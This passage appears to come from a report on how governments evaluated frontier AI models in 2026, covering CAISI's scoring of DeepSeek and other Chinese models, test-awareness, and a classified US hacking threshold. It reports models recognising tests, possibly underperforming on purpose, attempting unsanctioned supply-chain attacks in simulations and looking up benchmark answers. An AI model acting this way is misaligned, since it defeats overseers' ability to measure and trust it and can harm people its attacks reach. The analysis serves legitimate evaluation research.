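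Private testers have had the same trouble. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million of its transcripts for other cases and found none of similar or worse severity.

A government tester's mistakes can still be unusually dangerous, because it has several companies' strongest models with the filters off and directs them to carry out attacks. The maintainers on GitHub hadn't agreed to take part in a test and didn't know a government was running one. AISI also found a weakness in its own systems in 2026, when it spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a copy of its research platform. The fault, in its cloud systems, would have let an intruder impersonate other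 users. AISI fixed it and published the finding.

### Models that recognise a test

The institute can't say how far Mythos 5 believed during the incident that the maintainers were part of a fictional exercise, and describes its evidence as mixed. If the agent did believe this, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, but the maintainers would have been in just as much danger.

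Test environments contain many clues that an agent can use to work out who is testing it. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took some steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment doesn't show how often models do this during ordinary tests, or whether they act differently as a result.

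Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less when it succeeds on Zero Energy. It can't produce the right password hash by behaving well for the examiner, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes count even if it knew about the test. Failures are harder to interpret, because the UK AI Security Institute had found by late 2025 that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have failed deliberately, although nothing suggests that it did, and the range may simply have been too hard for it.

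The problem is worst in tests of how a model chooses to behave. Imagine a model that does something harmful in 20% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of tests, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − 0.2 × (1 − r))ⁿ

If a model like this never recognised a test, it would produce 30 clean runs about once in 800 attempts, so a tester who saw 30 clean runs could be confident that the model wasn't like this. If it recognised nine tests in ten, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 55%, and they would reveal very little. If it recognised every test, more runs wouldn't help.

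A bad result can also mislead. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks spread malicious code through software that other people rely on. The model may be more prone to such attacks generally, or it may be better at detecting that a simulation has no real victims. Testers could learn more by making the simulations more convincing and checking whether the rate falls.

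## From scores to a verdict: the evaluations of Chinese models

Agencies seldom publish test scores alone. They first combine them into a statement about the model, and even after a well-run test they have to choose which scores count and how much. CAISI's reports on Chinese models are useful for examining this step because CAISI has published most of the numbers, and because most of the models are open-weight, so their developers couldn't limit CAISI's access.

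On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) announced that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI added that, by DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as American models only two months old.

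DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical paper, which said V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek's estimate and the government's therefore differ by two to five months, not six.

### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI compared V4 with two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. The scores are percentages, and the last row gives the overall ability that CAISI calculated from them.

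| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
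| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All five | Estimated ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The three mathematics tests come from competitions for secondary-school students. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and used a statistical model to estimate V4's score on the full set. This shortcut is reasonable in principle. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the same family of methods to 192 language models and could predict their performance from 1–3% of the questions. But the estimation makes the hacking score less certain than the others, and CAISI didn't say how many puzzles it used.

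CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private. A model receives a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases in which the new version behaves like the old one.

### From scores to months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance p that a model solves a task is

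p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is a rearranged form of the equation for the simplest GLMM, the method that Keller and colleagues recommend, where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together. CAISI's data covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that V4 wasn't tested on.

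Under the equation, a model's odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities. If the equation is right, the ratio is the same for every task.

CAISI converts θ to a scale similar to chess Elo ratings. Every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). It should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 58% of the time on one that V4 solves one time in ten.

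No test in the table shows V4 and GPT-5.5 that far apart in the middle of the range. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5's odds were 71 to 29 and V4's were 32 to 68, a ratio of about five. This is consistent with the equation because every test includes tasks that are too easy or too hard for both models, which bring their average scores closer together.

CAISI then gets the eight months by looking back for the time when American models had V4's level of ability. This lag and the gap in ability can change independently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 460 points above V4, the day before V4 came out. A day earlier, the best American model in CAISI's table would have been Claude Opus 4.6, 199 points ahead of V4. GPT-5.5 more than doubled the gap but left the lag unchanged, because the lag depends on when an American model first matched V4.

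CAISI gives its estimate of V4's ability a 95% margin of error of 28 points either way, which doesn't account for the different tests another agency might have picked.

### How much depends on the choice of tests

CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one current benchmark each, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, so each of these tests counts for a fifth of the total across the nine tests in the table. PortBench counts for a tenth, and each mathematics test for a fifteenth. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on three of the nine tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which together carry half the weight.

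CAISI didn't publish averages, but anyone can calculate them from its table. The following figures are GPT-5.5's lead over V4 in percentage points, averaged within each domain and then across domains.

| Tests included | GPT-5.5's average lead |
|---|---|
| All nine | 20.0 |
| Without the two non-public tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 13.4 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond as well | 4.8 |

Weighting all nine tests equally gives an average of 14.4. These averages are cruder than CAISI's method, which works with odds. A rise from 96% to 99% is three points but multiplies the odds by about four, so dropping the three tests wouldn't shrink the Elo gap by the same proportion as it shrinks the average. The averages still show which tests produced most of the lead.

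By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 leads V4 by less than a point on the six remaining tests. Opus 4.6 was then less than three months old. DeepSeek's data can therefore be a fair summary of the tests on which V4 kept up, and CAISI's verdict a fair summary of a set that included the tests on which it fell behind.

The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to check because the May table leaves GPT-5 out. But CAISI had published GPT-5's scores on four of the same tests in December 2025. GPT-5 got 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 87% on GPQA, and 92% on both OTIS-AIME and SMT. V4 beat it on all four, by 11 points on the first and by three to five on the others. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two publications, which would make the scores less comparable. If it didn't, V4 must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests to come out level overall, and readers can't see GPT-5's results on those.

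Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace the large Elo difference to the same three benchmarks. They also object to how CAISI ran the coding tasks. CAISI gave every model a command line, a simple loop and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside richer software such as Claude Code. They argue that set-ups like CAISI's can make porting a program look impossible, even though an AI-assisted port of Bun, a large software project, changed a million lines of code.

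CAISI controlled tools and budgets to keep the models comparable. But the objection is fair, because judging what the best Chinese model can do also requires good elicitation. It's unclear which country's models would gain more from better tools, since American developers also train their models with their own software. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

### Contamination, saturation or selection

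Contamination of the public tests could explain V4's uneven results. If so, the two non-public tests, which CAISI describes as uncontaminated, would give a more accurate picture. But contamination can't explain everything, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on public puzzles.

Saturation could produce the same pattern without any leak, since a test can't show which models are better if most of them solve nearly everything. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) cites poor separation among top models as a reason to doubt that popular tests reflect the models' real abilities. CAISI's mathematics tests have this problem. On SMT 2025, Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview later scored 95.0%, slightly below V4. If the six easier tests can't separate the leading models, dropping the three difficult ones hides a real gap.

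The remaining possibility is that the suite favoured American models, by chance or by design. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, and the 2026 suite included a new, difficult test of each. There is an innocent reason for including them, since hacking is central to CAISI's security work and agents now write much of the world's software. An outside foundation made ARC-AGI-2. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 also beat another American model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, by 18 points, slightly more than Opus 4.6's lead over V4.

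Outsiders can rerun the public tests on V4, because anyone can download it. To tell contamination from saturation, they would also need fresh questions as hard as the old ones and DeepSeek's training data, which they don't have. They can't inspect PortBench's tasks to judge whether its choice of programs or languages suits some models better than others. CAISI has the tasks but can't see any developer's full training data either.

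The secret questions were also slightly more exposed to the American companies than to DeepSeek. CAISI ran V4 on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never received the tasks. CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it had to send the tasks outside its own systems. Nothing suggests that either company trained on them, but if PortBench stays in use for several generations of models, any leak is more likely to help the American companies.

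Even with perfect tests, a single ability score would hide differences in what models are good at. In CAISI's version of item response theory, a model's estimated ability on a fixed set of tasks depends only on how many it solves, which the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls the sufficiency of sum scores. A model that excels at mathematics but can't hack can therefore get the same ability score, θ, as one that is mediocre at everything. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. Those are sensible reasons, but they don't determine how much hacking should count in a country's overall standing.

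### What CAISI did to keep the comparison fair

CAISI committed to the whole suite in advance, so it couldn't drop benchmarks after seeing that V4 did well on them. It kept all three mathematics results, in which V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6. CAISI could still have chosen the suite based on earlier results, and outsiders would find the commitment easier to trust if it had published a dated list of the benchmarks beforehand.

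CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. This is good evidence that it ran the question-and-answer tests properly, but weaker evidence for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, where a model works through many steps with tools and the set-up matters more.

The cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. CAISI compared V4 only with GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public tests or cost significantly more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it. In September 2025, CAISI had found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. CAISI's decision to publish the new result is some evidence that it was not only trying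 to disparage Chinese models.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

The 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models, four American ones and 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It tested the models' security as well as their ability. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

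CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones, though the underlying rates are lower than that ratio might suggest. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated these narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. An English-speaking user would therefore see them about twice as often with DeepSeek V3.1 as with an American model.

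CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The score is the average share of CCP talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi's was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned that these figures weren't comparable with the earlier ones. Because the score depends so much on the language, a single figure for "Chinese AI" would be misleading. The measure also detects only agreement with Beijing's positions, so it would miss a model's bias towards any other government's.

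CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking modestly more capable than V3.1. That is fair on average, but the gains were uneven. Kimi scored nearly 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench but no higher on Cybench. It also scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Beijing company's model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Much of the apparent two-month improvement since V4 may come from GLM-5.2's hacking ability and a new mix of tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws in Google Chrome's code engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight tests that both models took, and its clear advantage was in hacking.

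The GLM-5.2 evaluation also shows how much a small choice, such as which prompt to use, can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, recommended for mathematics. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower, which is more than the difference between the leading models on those tests.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on. It tested the Chinese models without added filters because a user who downloads a model gets none. This reflects real use, but it means that part of the difference is between closed and open models, not between American and Chinese ones.

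Six days after that assessment, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint one, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week earlier but had not yet released its weights, and the model's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few hacking tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

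CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4% on ExploitBench. A different set-up could explain why the same model got two different scores on the same test within a week. The joint report acknowledged a larger weakness in its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, which was based on ExploitBench alone and so had an unusually wide margin of error.

In "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in April, so an open-weight developer needed only about three months to match that result once, though not as reliably. The agencies' main finding was that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the frontier, but the single success matters more for a company with a poorly defended network, especially since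 the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

### Other estimates of the gap

Most independent estimates published in 2026 put the gap at three to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that also combines many benchmarks into one index, found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Using the same index, Brand and Lambert estimated a gap of roughly three to seven months since early 2025. Two of the three Council on Foreign Relations fellows who assessed V4 in April, Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt, put the American lead at about seven months.

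Such figures have wide margins of error. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from about 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Some of the uncertainty may affect all the models alike, but the data aren't precise enough to settle disagreements over a single month.

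UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's own tests of V4, which covered only hacking. On short tasks, V4 matched a closed model five months older. On "The Last Ones", a long, multi-step task, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. This supports CAISI's view that V4 is weaker at such work than its scores on short questions suggest. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't tune the set-up for them.

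CAISI and the British institute differ more on the trend. CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, and one news report was headlined *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The British figures for hacking showed the gap shrinking to 4–7 months. The two agencies used different tests and starting dates, so both could be right.

The result of a private test of GLM-5.2 was consistent with CAISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed the model's hacking ability near that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with lower reliability. CAISI had also named Opus 4.6 as the closest match to GLM-5.2 in hacking.

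Chinese state media describe the same competition differently. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. A 3% gap and an eight-month lag can both be true, since V4 was also within five points of GPT-5.5 on tests that nearly every model passes.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47. It adds that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its mix of tests, which set Chinese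 models back slightly. The article predicts that the gap will reach as much as nine months, partly because of tighter limits on access to chips. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap no longer looks extreme, but a later widening doesn't prove that the estimate was right in May.

### Promoting and measuring

The agency that evaluates Chinese models is also American industry's main contact in government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its listed duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, and evaluating the systems of "adversaries". It also needs the voluntary cooperation of the companies whose models it uses as the standard in its reports.

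Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the 2025 results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation couldn't support the second claim, because the only foreign models it tested came from one Chinese company. CAISI was more careful. In its own text, it called the results preliminary and said that including a model was not an endorsement, as MeriTalk reported.

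Supporters of restrictions on DeepSeek welcomed the findings. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would help a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said they confirmed old warnings and compared DeepSeek to "Huawei on steroids". Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* objects that the evaluation contains no evidence of back doors, malicious code or stolen data. He is right, and this limits the comparison with Huawei, the telecoms company that American officials accuse of exposing networks to Chinese spying. But CAISI's hijacking tests showed that an outside attacker could turn an agent built on DeepSeek against its user, which is a good reason for caution whatever DeepSeek's intentions.

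CAISI's conflict of interest could push it to make Chinese models look weak, which would help it promote American industry, or dangerous, which would help it ask for money as a security agency. Senator Ted Budd cited the DeepSeek evaluation in a letter arguing that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI would become more critical (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The 2025 announcement presented DeepSeek as both far behind and a threat. Those claims are compatible, since a less capable model can also be easier to hijack, but together they suited every part of CAISI's mandate.

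Its staff have also published findings that didn't suit it. They found that V4 was cheaper than its American rival and that no public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI caught only OpenAI's models looking up Cybench answers, although it also checked models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Readers can largely trust CAISI's individual scores, particularly on public tests that anyone can repeat on a downloaded model. The overall verdict deserves less trust because it also depends on how the tests are weighted and on PortBench, which only CAISI can inspect. Since CAISI has a stake in the answer, it could help by publishing the lag under several reasonable weightings and letting the British institute run PortBench on the same models. The institute already works with CAISI and has no role in promoting American industry.

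## Thresholds: a classified test and a published pass mark

CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be eight months behind the American frontier, but this had no automatic consequence for DeepSeek because CAISI's finding wasn't tied to a threshold. In 2026 the United States set out to create a threshold for hacking ability, and it keeps both the test and the cut-off secret. China publishes the pass marks that public chatbots must reach, though these mostly concern what the chatbots tell users.

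### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's published text gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things. NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

They had to build "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced hacking abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify the tasks or the qualifying score. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. On a strict reading, that phrase could refer only to the choice of threshold, but most commentators think it also covers the decision about whether each model is covered.

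The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works in three steps.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered.

2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".

3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

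Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as running up to the public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have exclusive access after that, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The clause covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order.

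The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a dangerous model could escape review: its developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

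### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 4 August, officials described it to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to an Axios report relayed by Techdirt. They also said they wouldn't publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worry that firms left out of the briefing won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

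Axios also reported that the framework excludes open models, which nobody can recall after release. These models are already capable enough to be worth testing, since Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in July. Excluding them may make little difference for now, though, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

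Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, and the government's process for choosing trusted partners. It stresses that the group doesn't want the classified benchmarks or the threshold. It also quotes a White House official who, when asked about publishing unclassified material, said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

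More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework, Gold (2026) reported on 9 September in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. That month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the two sides had reached an agreement, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

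The government refused on 30 October, withholding in full all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
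| Draft executive order, 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners to developers, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, commercial confidentiality |

The national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified. The government's use of it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, or its seven pages may mix classified and unclassified material. If they are mixed, the government would normally have to release whatever it could separate, but it says in its letter that it can't reasonably separate any of the material. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

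The first message in the index that names trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore deciding who could use a new model before it had finished writing the rules for those decisions.

### Reasons to keep a hacking test secret

A test of hacking ability reveals some of the attacks that worry its author. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the secrecy but accepts that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the NSA published a task based on an unusual weakness in power-station software, it would tell foreign hackers where to look.

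Secrecy also protects the measurement from artificially low scores, whereas contamination usually inflates them. A model that reaches the threshold faces a delay, so its developer would gain from a low score. A developer that knew the tasks could train the model to fail at them, or at similar tasks, while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. Even knowing the cut-off would help, because the developer could test its checkpoints and submit one that scored just below it.

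The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy on different grounds. It argues that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which any government would want to keep private. It also doubts that there is much of a safety test to hide yet, since nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe.

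If that is right, the framework is weaker evidence of safety. A review that gives the government early use of a model may be valuable without establishing whether the model is safe to release to the public. Neither the government nor the developer could then justifiably treat a completed review as a finding that the model is safe.

### What the secrecy costs

CAISI and the British institute both published serious faults they had found in their own private tests. The NSA may be just as careful, but nobody outside government can check, and the order doesn't require the agency to disclose errors.

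Developers may not be able to check the result either. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its result without seeing the tasks or logs behind it. Hickok points out that staff without security clearance might not even learn the result.

Chance can decide the result when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose a test has 40 tasks, the threshold is 20 successes, and a model has a 45% chance of solving each task. Its expected score is 18, but it will score 20 or more by chance in about 32% of tests. A developer that could see the results for each task would have good reason to ask for another run.

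An unlimited right to reruns would cause the opposite error. A model with a 55% chance of passing each task should be covered, but it scores below the threshold in about 21% of tests. If its developer can run the test twice and keep the lower score, the model avoids coverage 38% of the time. A fair appeal therefore needs a rule fixed in advance, such as averaging all the runs, and someone other than the developer to decide whether the appeal is justified.

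The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside body with the necessary expertise can catch errors. The Federation proposes federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The objection holds even if the director acts in good faith. An official who sees a surprising score has to decide whether the model is dangerous or the threshold is in the wrong place. If the same office controls both the verdict and the threshold, and both are secret, it can move the threshold without anyone noticing, and two companies with equal scores could get different verdicts.

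The order requires the director to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. They may object to an odd decision, but they serve the same administration, so their agreement is a weaker check than an outsider's would be.

The government could fix much of this without publishing any test tasks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) uses export control as the model. For decades, the government kept its assessment methods classified but published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels at which its rules applied, so companies could work out whether the rules covered them.

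The comparison is only partly apt, because anyone can check the length of a key, but a model's hacking ability can be measured only with a particular test. A public cut-off would therefore mean little unless the test were public too. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review, while the secret test would determine the result. The screen would be rough, since a model trained with less computing power can sometimes be better at hacking than a larger one.

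A description in words would be safer to publish. The government could say that a model is covered if it can take over a hardened company network without human help. The UK institute used this kind of description when it reported on Zero Energy, whose contents remain private. The government could also publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the dated document that sets the exact threshold, just as a tester can publish a hash to commit to its questions. An inspector with clearance could later confirm that the threshold had not changed.

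The arguments for keeping the test secret don't justify hiding the procedure. A hacker would learn nothing about software from rules on how long a review lasts, who may appeal or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. The government may have good reason to withhold the partners' names, though not the criteria for choosing them. It says the names come from developers' confidential customer lists, and attackers could also use them to find out who has a powerful tool worth stealing.

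### How voluntary the reviews are

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ordering the company to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for all customers. Protect Democracy says the company had 90 minutes, and that the government had never before used this export-control power over access to an AI model.

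The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after letting a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI had already changed its own plans, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that two White House offices requested the limited release and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, personally pressed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to get other agencies' approval. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

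RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said publicly it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light for a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that report and argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

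The description is legally accurate. The order doesn't compel anyone, and Just Security argues that it couldn't have created a licence unless an existing statute authorised it or Congress passed a new one. The Commerce Department's directive doesn't contradict the no-licence clause, since it relied on export controls, not section 3. But a company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider everything the government can do, and in June the government showed that it could remove a product from the market in an evening. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, out of caution about its own model, but outsiders can't tell because a company acting out of fear would have done the same.

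### Whether a test drove the June decisions

No test score is publicly known to have led to either decision. The classified process wasn't due until August, so there may not have been a threshold for the models to cross.

In Anthropic's case, a jailbreak seems to have been the trigger. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that the report of the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, and that the decision didn't rest on any formal testing process or agreed threshold. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which suggests that the state of federal defences also mattered.

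If somebody showed that a customer could use a jailbreak to reach Fable's full hacking ability, officials had a serious reason to act quickly. But a jailbreak is evidence about a model's safeguards, while the order's threshold measures its ability. Even if the classified test had existed in June, it wouldn't have settled whether the jailbreak justified a shutdown.

The record for GPT-5.6 is thinner. thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes an Axios source who said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. That implies someone compared the model with Mythos, but the source didn't say who or with what test. OpenAI had shown the government the model's capabilities before the launch, so officials may have relied on the company's own results, a government test, or both.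 Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico, quoted by PYMNTS.

If the framework is ever published, it might show whether later decisions have a firmer basis. It might also explain why the government asked developers in September to withhold new models from the British institute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the framework restricts sharing with foreign governments.

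### China's published pass mark

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required a security assessment for generative AI services that can influence public opinion. In February 2024 TC260, the standards committee, published the method in the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but a company that wants regulators to accept its assessment has good reason to follow it.

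The company offering the service writes its own question banks and either runs the tests itself or hires an outside assessor. The 2024 document gives these minimums:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
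| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

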